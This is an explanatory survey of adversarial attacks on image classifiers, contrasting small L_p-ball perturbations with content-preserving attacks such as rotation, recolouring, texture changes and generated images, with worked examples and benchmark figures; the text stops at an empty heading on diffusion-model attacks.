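# Content-preserving versus small L_p-ball adversarial attacks as a direction for robustness research

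## Adversarial examples and the L_p ball

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The usual test case is an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. The attacker tries to make it mislabel a picture, for instance by calling a cat a truck. Researchers in adversarial robustness try to build models that output the right label anyway. Most have assumed that the attacker can change each pixel value only slightly. Since at least 2018, critics have objected that real attackers face no such limit, and some want researchers to let the attacker make any change that leaves the content of the picture clear to a person.

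Surprising errors by image classifiers drew interest only once errors had become rare. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, dates this change to about 2013, when classifiers began to match human scores on several benchmarks. That year Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, used a network's gradients (which show how the output responds to each pixel value) to find small changes to correctly labelled photographs that made the network mislabel them. To a person, the original and altered pictures typically looked the same. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published a similar gradient-based attack a little earlier. Szegedy's group also found that the altered pictures transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network often fools another. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens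 and Szegedy gave a fast way to make such images, trained a network on them, and argued for the measure of change that most later work has used.

The term "adversarial example" has broadened since the 2013 paper, which used it for a tiny alteration of a clean image. Goodfellow, who coined the phrase, now prefers the broad definition given above, under which the input need not be an alteration of anything. For example, a phone photo of an apple inside a mesh bag counts if the photographer was looking for a setting that would cause the model to fail. The model Goodfellow tried labelled the photo "material". The attacker also need not succeed, so it makes sense to talk about a model's error rate on adversarial examples.

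A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask researchers to specify these, along with who moves first, before reporting a result. A targeted attacker needs one particular wrong label, as when an intruder must pass for a specific employee, while an untargeted attacker needs only some error. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Nearly all the difficulty arises when the defender moves first, because if the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect samples of its output and train on them. The L_p ball is one way to define the set of inputs the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues divide such sets into five categories, ranging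 from undetectable changes to no restriction.

### Measuring a change

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, 3,072 values in all, and researchers usually scale them to run from 0 to 1. Image files store each value as a whole number up to 255, which is why the literature states budgets as fractions of 255. Subtract the original from the altered picture, value by value, and the result is the change, written δ. The L_p norms are different ways of giving δ a size:

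- L_infinity is the largest change to any single value.
- L_2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L_0 is the number of values that changed at all, however much each one moved. (Strictly it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)

The L_p ball of radius epsilon around an image is the set of all images within L_p distance epsilon of it. For L_infinity, the ball is a box, because each pixel value can change by up to epsilon independently of the others.

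These sizes can differ greatly from how large a change looks to a person. In a row of eight pixels that alternate between 0 and 1, sliding the fine striped pattern along by one pixel turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. This change has an L_infinity size of 1, the largest possible, and an L_2 size of the square root of 8, about 2.83. Adding 0.03 to every pixel of the original row instead gives an L_infinity size of 0.03 and an L_2 size of about 0.085, ignoring that a real file would cap the values at 1. Both changes have an L_0 size of 8 because they alter every pixel, but the slide is more than thirty times larger by the other two measures, even though a person would see stripes in both cases.

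On a real benchmark, too, a change that preserves an image's content can fall far outside the L_p ball. The usual L_infinity budget for 32 by 32 colour images is 8/255, or about 0.031. The largest L_2 change within that budget alters all 3,072 values by the full amount and has a size of 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74. Raising the red channel by 0.3 throughout tints the whole picture, but a truck in it is still recognisable as a truck. This tint alters 1,024 values, so its L_2 size is 0.3 times 32, or 9.6, which is more than five times the largest L_2 change in the ball. Its L_infinity size is nearly ten times the budget.

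### Attack and defence inside the ball

Given a model f, an image x and its true label y, the attacker looks for the permitted change that does the most damage:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ of L_p size at most ε

Training normally reduces the loss, which is large when the model puts little probability on the true label. Instead of maximizing the loss within a fixed L_p ball, some attackers look for the smallest perturbation δ that produces any error.

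Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search for a solution. The attacker starts from a random change inside the ball, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result has left the ball, the attacker projects it back to the nearest point inside. For L_infinity that means only the sign of the gradient counts, and the projection simply cuts off any change larger than epsilon:

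new δ = clip(old δ + α · sign(gradient), from −ε to +ε)

Then the cycle repeats. The attacker is increasing the loss, so the "descent" in the name refers to descent on the negative of the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 to attack training images. A value that starts unchanged and keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps, and the remaining steps revise the values whose best direction has since changed. The search is not guaranteed to end at the worst point in the ball.

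Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the trainer runs the attack against the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Formally, this is a min-max problem of finding the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss. The 2015 version used a single fast step, and the resulting model resisted that attack but not others that used more computation. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), trained against the multi-step search, and most leading defences are based on their method. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

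Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal version as the share of images for which the smallest change that causes an error is larger than epsilon. Nobody can compute that smallest change exactly for a large network. An attack can only find some change that causes an error, and it may fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor, so every measured score is an upper estimate. The choice of epsilon also affects how defences rank. In the same paper, moving it away from the customary value shifted 17 defences on one standard test by at least five places in the L_2 ranking.

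A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's prediction on a given input, so it covers every attack within that set, including those nobody has invented yet. For example, suppose a model only takes weighted sums of pixel values, the right label leads its nearest rival by 0.5, and the absolute values of the weights behind that lead add up to 10. If no pixel value can move by more than 8/255, the lead can shrink by at most 10 times 0.031, about 0.31, so the label cannot flip. For deep networks, the proof has to carry such bounds through every layer, and they tend to get looser along the way. Models trained to keep the bounds tight are usually less accurate. One such model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered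 images correctly. Goodfellow also pointed out that each certificate from the certified defences of 2018 held for only one particular norm ball.

### Why the ball became standard

Goodfellow says researchers keep epsilon small for a reason related to labels. He calls it a common misconception that the goal is to keep people from noticing the change, and Gilmer and colleagues found that many papers do reason this way.

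Scoring a model on an attacked image requires knowing the correct label for that image. An attacker can produce millions of new images that aren't in any dataset, and having people label each one is slow and expensive. A norm ball avoids this because an attacked image close enough to a labeled test image can be given the same label, so the evaluation can run without human judges. On this account, the change to the image doesn't need to be imperceptible. Epsilon should be as large as possible without changing the true class, because a larger ball tests the model on more of the possible inputs. If there were some way to label every possible input, Goodfellow would be willing to abandon the ball and test on all of them.

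The same reasoning favours L_infinity over L_2, at least for pictures. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale scans. The closest pair from different classes by L_2 was a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 clearly recognisable but had an L_2 size of 4.8. An L_2 ball big enough to admit this harmless noise would therefore also admit changes that turn one digit into another. By L_infinity, the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so a ball can admit the noise without admitting a change of class. This works because a limit on the change to each pixel stops the attacker from concentrating large changes in the few strokes that separate a 4 from a 9. This is one comparison on one simple dataset, and Goodfellow says that the best norm depends on the task. For malware, the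 natural set of changes would be edits to the code that keep its function.

Norms are also easy to program and to prove results about, as in the projection step and the certificate above. Goodfellow nevertheless called the ball a toy game for basic research and never presented it as a realistic model of attackers.

### Current scores

Automatic labels made possible a public leaderboard, RobustBench, which tests submitted models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It also accepts results from outside evaluators who find stronger attacks. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "ship", with an L_infinity budget of 8/255. On this list, an ordinary model classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The 2018 model from Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. As of April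 2026, the top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%, after training with 300 million synthetic images. A modified version of that model scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, which gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and 73.10% under a stronger attack.

For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaderboard's best ImageNet model at 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy, and notes that the newest model on the site dates from 2024. Outside the leaderboard, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached a higher robust accuracy of 71.0% with a one-billion-parameter model and web-scale data, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack.

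These gains come with lower accuracy on unmodified images. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists with conventionally trained ones, and none matched the accuracy of the best conventional model for its dataset; on ImageNet the most robust model trails by 12.2 points. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their own CIFAR-10 training runs and predict that adding computing power will raise robust accuracy only to about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. The forecast assumes present methods, so a better training algorithm could prove it wrong. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues question whether the huge synthetic training sets resemble the test images closely enough to inflate recent scores.

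Critics of the ball argue that progress on these scores has little relevance to what real attackers do, because shifting or tinting a picture can move it far outside the ball without changing what a person sees in it. Defenders reply that researchers can label every attacked input automatically, prove results and compare defences fairly only inside such a ball. They add that even this easier problem is unsolved, since the best models still fail on a quarter of slightly altered thumbnails.

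## What it means to preserve content

The red-tinted truck lies far outside the L_p ball, but anyone can see that it is still a truck. Allowing an attacker to make such changes requires another rule for which changes are permitted. Researchers use several rules and disagree about even ordinary edits, mostly because they differ on whether the attacker must start from a given image and whether people may notice the change.

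### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the model:

| Category | Who chooses the starting point | What must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance: the attacker receives a random example from the data | Everything a person could detect |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance, as above | The content: a picture of a particular person must clearly still show that person |
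| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | The appearance of a real input |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | A payload, such as "some cat", or the harmful function of a piece of malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing |

The middle column matters because many attackers do not care which example they use. Earlier work on spam filters made the same distinction. A spammer who must deliver one particular message has to preserve its content, while a spammer who only wants some advertisement to get through can write a new one. The idea of a starting point hardly applies to a disguise if the guard never sees the attacker's undisguised face, because nobody can then compare the two.

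An indistinguishable change also preserves content, at least when people are the judges. Gilmer and colleagues describe a continuum along which people first notice a change and later can no longer make out the content. They also allow for degrees of noticeability, since an attack may benefit from being hard to spot even if it does not depend on that.

Preserving content is different from looking real. A passport photo with a moustache inked on it still shows its owner, even though it has obviously been altered. Replacing it with a clean photo of a stranger would give an image that looks real but has lost the content entirely.

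Of the five categories, Gilmer and colleagues place the L_p ball nearest to indistinguishable perturbation, but they consider it a poor match because many changes that are hard to see have a large norm. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences, and no value of epsilon accounts for these factors.

### The same content, for which task?

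The content-preserving category needs a definition of content. The general form is:

allowed set for x = every x′ that people judge to have the same content as x, for the task at hand

The judge in this formula is usually called an oracle. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defines an oracle as a decision process that generates the true labels for one specific task. In image classification, it is often a group of human annotators. If o(x) is the oracle's label for x, the allowed set is every x′ with o(x′) = o(x), and the attack succeeds when the model misclassifies such an x′. The definition has no epsilon, so the set includes the tinted truck however large the change in its pixels. It excludes a handwritten 4 that a small smudge has turned into a 9, because the oracle's label has changed.

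What counts as the same verdict depends on the task. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh et al., 2025) lets the user choose what to preserve, which it calls the concept. The concept may be a physical object such as a rubber duck, a particular corgi puppy with a lighter left cheek, or corgis in general. Pose, viewpoint and background can change. Replacing the puppy with another corgi preserves the content if the concept is corgis in general, but not if it is that puppy. An attack on a single image is the special case in which the concept consists of that image alone.

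The content can also be more specific than the model's label. A spam filter only decides between spam and not spam, but a spammer with a particular message to deliver has to preserve that message.

In homework, the content is a question that a student can answer. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, alter the pictures in multiple-choice exercises so that AI assistants tend to choose a wrong answer the teacher picked in advance. A student who copies from an assistant then reproduces a telltale pattern of errors. For this to be fair, the altered exercise must keep its meaning and intended difficulty for human students. Blurring the scale on a diagram would leave the diagram recognisable but could make the question harder or even impossible to answer.

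With software, preserving content may have nothing to do with human perception. Modified malware has to keep working, and the test is to run it. A one-character edit that no reader notices can stop a program from running, so the rule that an indistinguishable change preserves content holds only when people are the judges of content.

Even for images, human judgment is an imperfect test of whether content is preserved. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) describes human perception as a proxy, because the labels in an image dataset record what people thought they saw, and nobody has checked them against a verified truth. People also disagree about what they see, as they did over the colour of "the dress" in a widely shared photograph.

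People's judgements of an image's class also depend on viewing time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some pictures contained noise optimised to make ten image classifiers see the wrong class. The noise changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet attacks. It was noticeable, but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still see the original class. It still influenced which class people chose in the brief time they had. A definition that relies on human judgement therefore has to specify how long the judges may look.

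Elsayed and colleagues also object to defining a model's mistakes as departures from human judgement, because people can be wrong. For example, people in a hurry often misjudge whether a number is prime, but the correct answer can be checked independently. Object recognition has no such check, particularly for edited photographs. In their own experiment, they therefore used the label that people had given to the unedited picture.

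A deeper worry is that nobody can write down the allowed set. Gilmer and colleagues concede that no obvious function decides whether a change preserves content. A blog commentary on their paper describes a content-preserving change as one that keeps the input within a "perceptual equivalence class", meaning the inputs that an outside observer who knows the task would treat as the same. The commentary also raises the question of whether working out these classes is any easier than working out how the observer solves the task. If it isn't, specifying the attack is as hard as building the perfect classifier. This difficulty is an obstacle to proving anything about the whole set, but it matters less for testing, because a researcher can make an image and then ask people whether its content is preserved.

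### Which label counts as the truth

There is a further choice hidden in the word "wrong". *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) lists three definitions of error for an altered version x′ of an input x. Here f is the model's prediction and c is the true label:

- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′)
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x)

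If the model was right about x and the change doesn't alter the true label, all three agree. Researchers usually assume this inside a small ball, so they seldom need to say which of the three they mean.

The choice of definition matters when the changes are larger. Suppose a face-recognition model correctly names Maria, and an attacker replaces her photograph with one of her sister Ana. If the model now answers "Ana", it is right, but its answer is an error under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. If it still answers "Maria", it is wrong, but its answer is an error only under the error-region definition. So when an attacker can alter a picture freely, someone has to check what the new picture shows to judge whether the model is right.

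The model under attack can also affect whether a change keeps the true label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) calls an attack oracle-invariant if the human label stays the same and oracle-sensitive if it changes. The paper analyses a simplified two-class problem in which one feature matches the true label about 90% of the time and many others are weakly related to it. An attack on an ordinary classifier exploits the weak features, so the human label stays the same. An attack on a robust classifier has to change the strong feature, which alters what a human sees. The analysis covers only this artificial problem, but it shows why researchers cannot assume that one search method always preserves content.

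### Definitions without a starting image

Some definitions drop the original picture altogether. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, create images from nothing with a neural network. Their example is a stop sign that someone has manufactured to fool a classifier, perhaps smaller than usual or in a different font, which drivers would still recognise. They begin with the set of all images that look realistic to people, and define:

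unrestricted adversarial example = any realistic-looking x with f(x) ≠ o(x)

Their definition of a conventional adversarial example also requires the example to be within distance epsilon of a correctly classified test image that has the same human label. Every conventional example therefore satisfies the unrestricted definition.

The unrestricted definition also includes ordinary test photographs that the model misclassifies, even though no attacker designed them. Gilmer and colleagues call it a "test set attack" when an attacker submits unaltered test examples in the hope of such an error. Any model with less than perfect test accuracy is vulnerable to this attack, which makes robustness harder to distinguish from accuracy.

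To apply the definition, Song and colleagues paid five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label each generated image and took the majority vote as the true label. Workers could also choose "N/A" if an image did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. In a trial on ordinary handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. The researchers chose to classify digits and to sort celebrity faces into female and male because these tasks are less ambiguous than labeling images from datasets such as CIFAR-10. In the face task, all women's faces count as having the same content.

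*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets a much stricter standard. It proposes a contest in which a model must tell birds from bicycles. Attackers may submit any image, but at least three people must judge it, and all of them must answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must fill at least half of the image, lie entirely within the frame and have nothing in front of it. Paintings and toys do not qualify, but photorealistic renderings do. The model may decline to answer, so only a confident mistake counts against it.

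The two voting rules can give very different results. Suppose each judge independently has a 90% chance of giving the expected label. A majority of five judges will then give it about 99% of the time, but three judges will all give it only 73% of the time. If each judge's chance falls to 60%, the figures are 68% and 22%. The majority rule admits borderline pictures, on which some model errors are understandable. The unanimous rule avoids this problem, but it also excludes pictures such as a sparrow half hidden by a branch, which most people would recognise easily and a deployed model should too.

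*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the starting image with a sentence. The attacker must produce something that matches the sentence but makes the model output something conceptually different. The boundary of a sentence's meaning is hard to draw. If the sentence calls for a husky and the model outputs "malamute", people may disagree about whether the model has failed, but "toaster" is clearly a failure. Hu and colleagues use a hierarchy of labels to make the boundary clearer when they score attacks.

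### Preserving content and going unnoticed

Of all these definitions, only indistinguishable perturbation forbids a change that people can see. Some researchers who study unrestricted attacks nevertheless want the result to go unnoticed, and their definition has three conditions:

1. People give the attacked image the same label as the original.
2. The model gives it a wrong label.
3. When people rate how modified the attacked images look, the average rating stays within a set tolerance of the average for untouched images.

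For example, the raters might use a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with a tolerance of 0.2. If untouched photographs average 0.9, the attacked ones must average between 0.7 and 1.1. The third condition applies to an attack's output as a whole, so an attack can meet it even if one image is unconvincing. The raters also need not see the original next to the attacked version, so a very large change can pass if the result looks like an ordinary photograph. This makes the condition looser than indistinguishability as Gilmer and colleagues define it.

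Requiring that a change go unnoticed conflicts directly with the content-preserving category, under which the change may be as obvious as the attacker likes. People watching a pirated boxing match can see that the picture is oddly cropped, but they don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. A researcher tests for preserved content by asking people what a picture shows, and tests whether a change goes unnoticed by asking whether somebody has altered the picture. Shown a photograph of Maria with a bright green face, people will recognize Maria and also say that the picture has definitely been altered.

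Elsayed and colleagues point out that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible by definition, none could ever fool a person, because changing how someone classifies a picture means changing what they perceive. Many researchers still require changes to be imperceptible because that is a convenient way to guarantee that content is preserved. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which studies a neural network that evaluates medical scans, gives this reason for the requirement. An imperceptible change does preserve content as long as a human reader supplies the true label, but a change can also preserve content while being obvious, since a reader may see at once that a scan is too bright and still find everything in it.

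Researchers who confuse content preservation with imperceptibility end up arguing about different claims. Suppose one team reports that recolouring defeats a robust classifier, and a critic replies that anybody could spot the recolouring. Both can be right. The reply refutes a claim that the attack is stealthy, but it doesn't count against a claim about content unless someone in the situation is checking for altered pictures. The opposite error is to call an attack imperceptible because workers still labelled its images correctly. The workers may have noticed the change in every image and not reported it because nobody asked.

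The same confusion affects attack success rates. Suppose an attack turns every face green and fools a model 90% of the time, but people can still identify every face. Its success rate is 90% if an attack only has to preserve content, and zero if the change must also go unnoticed. Readers can't compare two published success rates without knowing which rule each team applied.

### One photograph, five edits

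Take a photograph of Maria in which her face fills more than half the frame and nothing is in front of it. A face-recognition model has to name the person shown. The attacker tries five edits:

- noise too faint for anyone to see
- a recolouring that turns her skin bright green
- a thick black line across her cheek
- a convincing new background
- a photograph of a different woman in place of Maria's

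We assume that the model misnames the person in the edited picture every time, so the only question is whether each definition admits the edit. For content-constrained input, we take the payload to be "a woman's face". Brown and colleagues wrote their rules for birds and bicycles, and the table extends them to named people.

| Definition | Faint noise | Green skin | Line on cheek | New background | Different woman |
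|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity ball, 8/255 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-suspicious input | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Content-constrained input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unconstrained input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
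| Brown and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same label and unnoticed | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Only the faint noise qualifies under every definition. Song and colleagues' definition leaves the green skin unclear, because it admits only realistic-looking images and lets the workers decide what is legitimate. Some workers would click on Maria's name, and others on "N/A". Brown and colleagues reject the line because it covers part of her face. They would accept it on the wall behind her, and in neither case does it matter to them whether anyone notices it.

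The picture of a different woman is the hardest case. It is not a content-preserving perturbation because it no longer shows Maria. Song and colleagues' definition doesn't require an original for comparison, so the picture counts as adversarial if the model gets the woman's own name wrong. If the model only classified faces as female or male, her correct label would be the same as Maria's. The picture would then also satisfy the "same label and unnoticed" definition if the model called her male and the photograph looked real.

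Whether the new background preserves the photograph's content also depends on the task. It does for face recognition, where only Maria's identity matters. If the photograph is supposed to show where she was on a particular evening, the background is the content, so the attack doesn't preserve it.

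## How content-preserving attacks are made

Nobody can list all the edits that leave Maria recognisable, so an attacker cannot simply search through them. Researchers instead pick one kind of edit that they expect to preserve content, describe it with some adjustable numbers, and search for the numbers that do the most damage. If T is the edit and ω stands for its parameters, the problem is:

maximise loss(f(T(x, ω)), y) over all permitted ω

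*Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) uses this form for warped images and notes that it could extend to other transformations. Attacks inside the L_p ball also fit this form. In these attacks, T adds δ to the image, so for a 32 by 32 colour image it has 3,072 parameters, one for each pixel value. If T rotates the image, the angle is the only parameter, but changing it can alter nearly every pixel value by a large amount.

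Ideally, a change would count as permitted if people still saw the same content, but a search may try hundreds of settings, and nobody can ask people about each one. Every attack therefore relies on a stand-in for human judgement, such as a limit on the angle or an image generator that usually produces realistic pictures.

### Rotation, shifting and warping

The simplest attacks move pixels around. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotate an image around its centre and then shift it, using one parameter for the angle and two for the horizontal and vertical shifts. They treat the content as preserved if the rotation is at most 30 degrees and the shift in each direction is at most about 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. For example, a pixel ten places to the right of the centre, rotated by 30 degrees and shifted three places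 to the right, ends up 11.66 places to the right of the centre and 5 places above or below it. Because that position is between grid points, the program blends neighbouring pixels to fill the grid.

Because the attack has only three parameters, an angle and two shifts, Engstrom and colleagues could try a full grid of 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, 775 combinations in all. They compared this with picking the worst of ten random settings, and with 200 steps of projected gradient descent, the usual method for attacks inside the L_p ball. The grid search cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 92.62% to 2.80%, and the ten random tries cut it to 20.13%. Projected gradient descent was the weakest, cutting it only to 62.69%. When they plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks, and gradient methods tend to get stuck on the nearest one.

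Rotation also pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame, so lost content might cause some of the errors. To check this, the researchers added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new models on the bordered images. Grid search still cut accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move separately. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from some location in the original, and the attacker chooses the horizontal and vertical offset, which makes 2,048 parameters for a 32 by 32 picture. If the location is a quarter of the way from a pixel of value 0.2 to a neighbour of value 0.6, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.3. Since this blend varies smoothly with the offsets, a gradient-based optimiser can adjust them all together. It minimises:

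attack loss + 0.05 × (sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels' offsets)

The second term is a proxy for preserving content. It penalises tearing and crumpling, but it doesn't penalise shifting the whole picture, because all the offsets are then equal. The attack made a small CIFAR-10 network output a chosen wrong label in 99.56% of cases, and the published examples look almost unchanged. But a smooth distortion can still change the correct label. For example, gently bending the upper strokes of a handwritten 4 until they meet would produce a 9.

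### Colour and texture

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, change colours and leave everything in its place. They describe each pixel by its hue (a position on the colour wheel from 0 to 1), its saturation (how vivid the colour is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). The attack adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation of every pixel, and keeps the value fixed. Take an orange-brown pixel with red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2:

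1. The largest number is 0.8, so the value is 0.8. The gap between the largest and smallest is 0.6, so the saturation is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. When red is largest, the hue is (green − blue)/(6 × gap), here 0.2/3.6 = 0.056.
2. Suppose the attacker draws a hue shift of +0.5 and a saturation shift of −0.25. The hue becomes 0.556 and the saturation 0.5. (A hue above 1 would wrap around to the start of the wheel, and the program would cut off a saturation outside the range from 0 to 1.)
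3. To convert back, the largest number is still 0.8 and the smallest is now 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A hue of 0.556 is a third of the way from cyan to blue. Blue is therefore 0.8, red is 0.4, and green is a third of the way down from 0.8 to 0.4, about 0.67.

The pixel is now light blue, and its blue value has risen by 0.6, about nineteen times the usual L_infinity budget of 8/255. The attacker applies the same two shifts to the whole picture and submits it. If the model still classifies it correctly, the attacker draws two new shifts, up to 1,000 times. The range for the saturation shift starts at zero and widens with each trial, so the search tries milder changes first. A shift of −0.25, for example, cannot come up until a quarter of the trials are done. This random search over two numbers reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first random hue shift fooled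 the network on more than 14% of the images.

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack tries to preserve content by keeping the value channel fixed, which is supposed to preserve the shapes of objects. They cite psychological research showing that people name new objects by shape more than by colour. The argument works for trucks and frogs, but it would fail for a task such as telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Keeping value fixed doesn't fully preserve light and dark either. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, yet yellow looks much brighter, so a hue shift can weaken an outline that people rely on.

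Later colour attacks use the Lab colour space, which separates perceived lightness from a green–red axis and a blue–yellow axis. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) also uses a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a category such as "sky" or "wall", to find four kinds of region where viewers notice odd colours. The attack does not recolour people, keeps vegetation between green and yellow, and keeps sky and water between green and blue. It can give anything else, such as the wall behind Maria, any colour. The attack again searches at random, making larger changes in later trials.

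*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) replaces such hand-written rules with a neural network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network takes the lightness of the picture, some colour hints, and a mask showing where the hints apply. The attack, cAdv, uses gradient steps to adjust the hints and the mask until the coloured picture fools the classifier. The colouring network also outputs a confidence for each pixel's colour. The attack starts from hints that match the original where confidence is high, as with a grey road, and the colour is freer to change where confidence is low, as with an umbrella. The researchers first tried altering the colouring network's weights, which was easier to optimise but gave unrealistic colours. In one picture the road turned blue and the classifier labelled a clearly visible car as a tench,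 a fish that it had probably learned to associate with blue water.

Their companion attack, tAdv, changes texture. It finds the picture of the target class that most resembles the original and pushes the original's texture statistics towards it, as style-transfer programs do to make a photograph look like a painting. Too many steps would make the photograph look painted, so the attack relies mostly on a cap on the number of steps to preserve content. Both attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time against three ImageNet models whose internals the attacker could see, but only 18% to 35% of the time when the attacker prepared the image on one model and tested it on another.

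Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, attribute such low transfer to the cautious stand-ins, which leave too few colours to choose from. They compiled a library of real colour schemes, 20 for each of 150 categories such as "car" or "mountain". For each image, the attack draws 50 combinations of schemes, recolours the picture with each, and keeps the version that most increases a substitute model's error. The recolouring applies a 3 by 3 matrix to each pixel's colour, and gradient steps then adjust the matrix's nine entries by up to 0.2. The attack repeats this process ten times and keeps the best result. Images prepared on one network (ResNet-18) fooled another (VGG-19) 72.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the hue and saturation shift and 27.8% for ColorFool. These rates include VGG-19's ordinary mistakes, which it made on 11.4% of the unaltered images.

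*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes an attack that adjusts a network's feature maps rather than something as simple as a colour. An encoder network produces these maps from the picture, the attack rescales the average and spread of each map, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. As a proxy for preserving content, the attack limits the rescaling and penalises drift from the intended features. An entry built on this work took first place among 1,559 teams in a 2021 contest for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet models.

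### Generating a picture from nothing

Song and colleagues dispense with the original picture, as their definition allows. They train a conditional generative network, which takes a class label and a list of random numbers, z, and outputs a picture of that class. To get a picture of a 3 that a classifier reads as an 8, Song and colleagues fix the label at 3 and adjust z by gradient descent on a loss with three parts:

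- a term that falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident that the picture shows an 8
- a penalty for moving z far from its random starting point, which keeps the search from ending at the same picture every time
- a term that falls as a second classifier, trained along with the generator, becomes more confident that the picture shows a 3

The generator and the second classifier together serve as a proxy for content. The second classifier is also a neural network, so the search could fool it too. Song and colleagues only hypothesise that its mistakes are mostly unrelated to those of the attacked model, which is partly why they paid people to label the results. Success rates exceeded 84% on handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. Bhattad and colleagues object that such attacks usually fail to scale to datasets as complex as ImageNet, where the generators of the time produced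 poorer pictures.

A related group of attacks uses a conditional generator to edit attributes of an existing picture, such as how far a person's mouth is open. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) classifies these attacks as unrestricted.

### Searching inside a diffusion model

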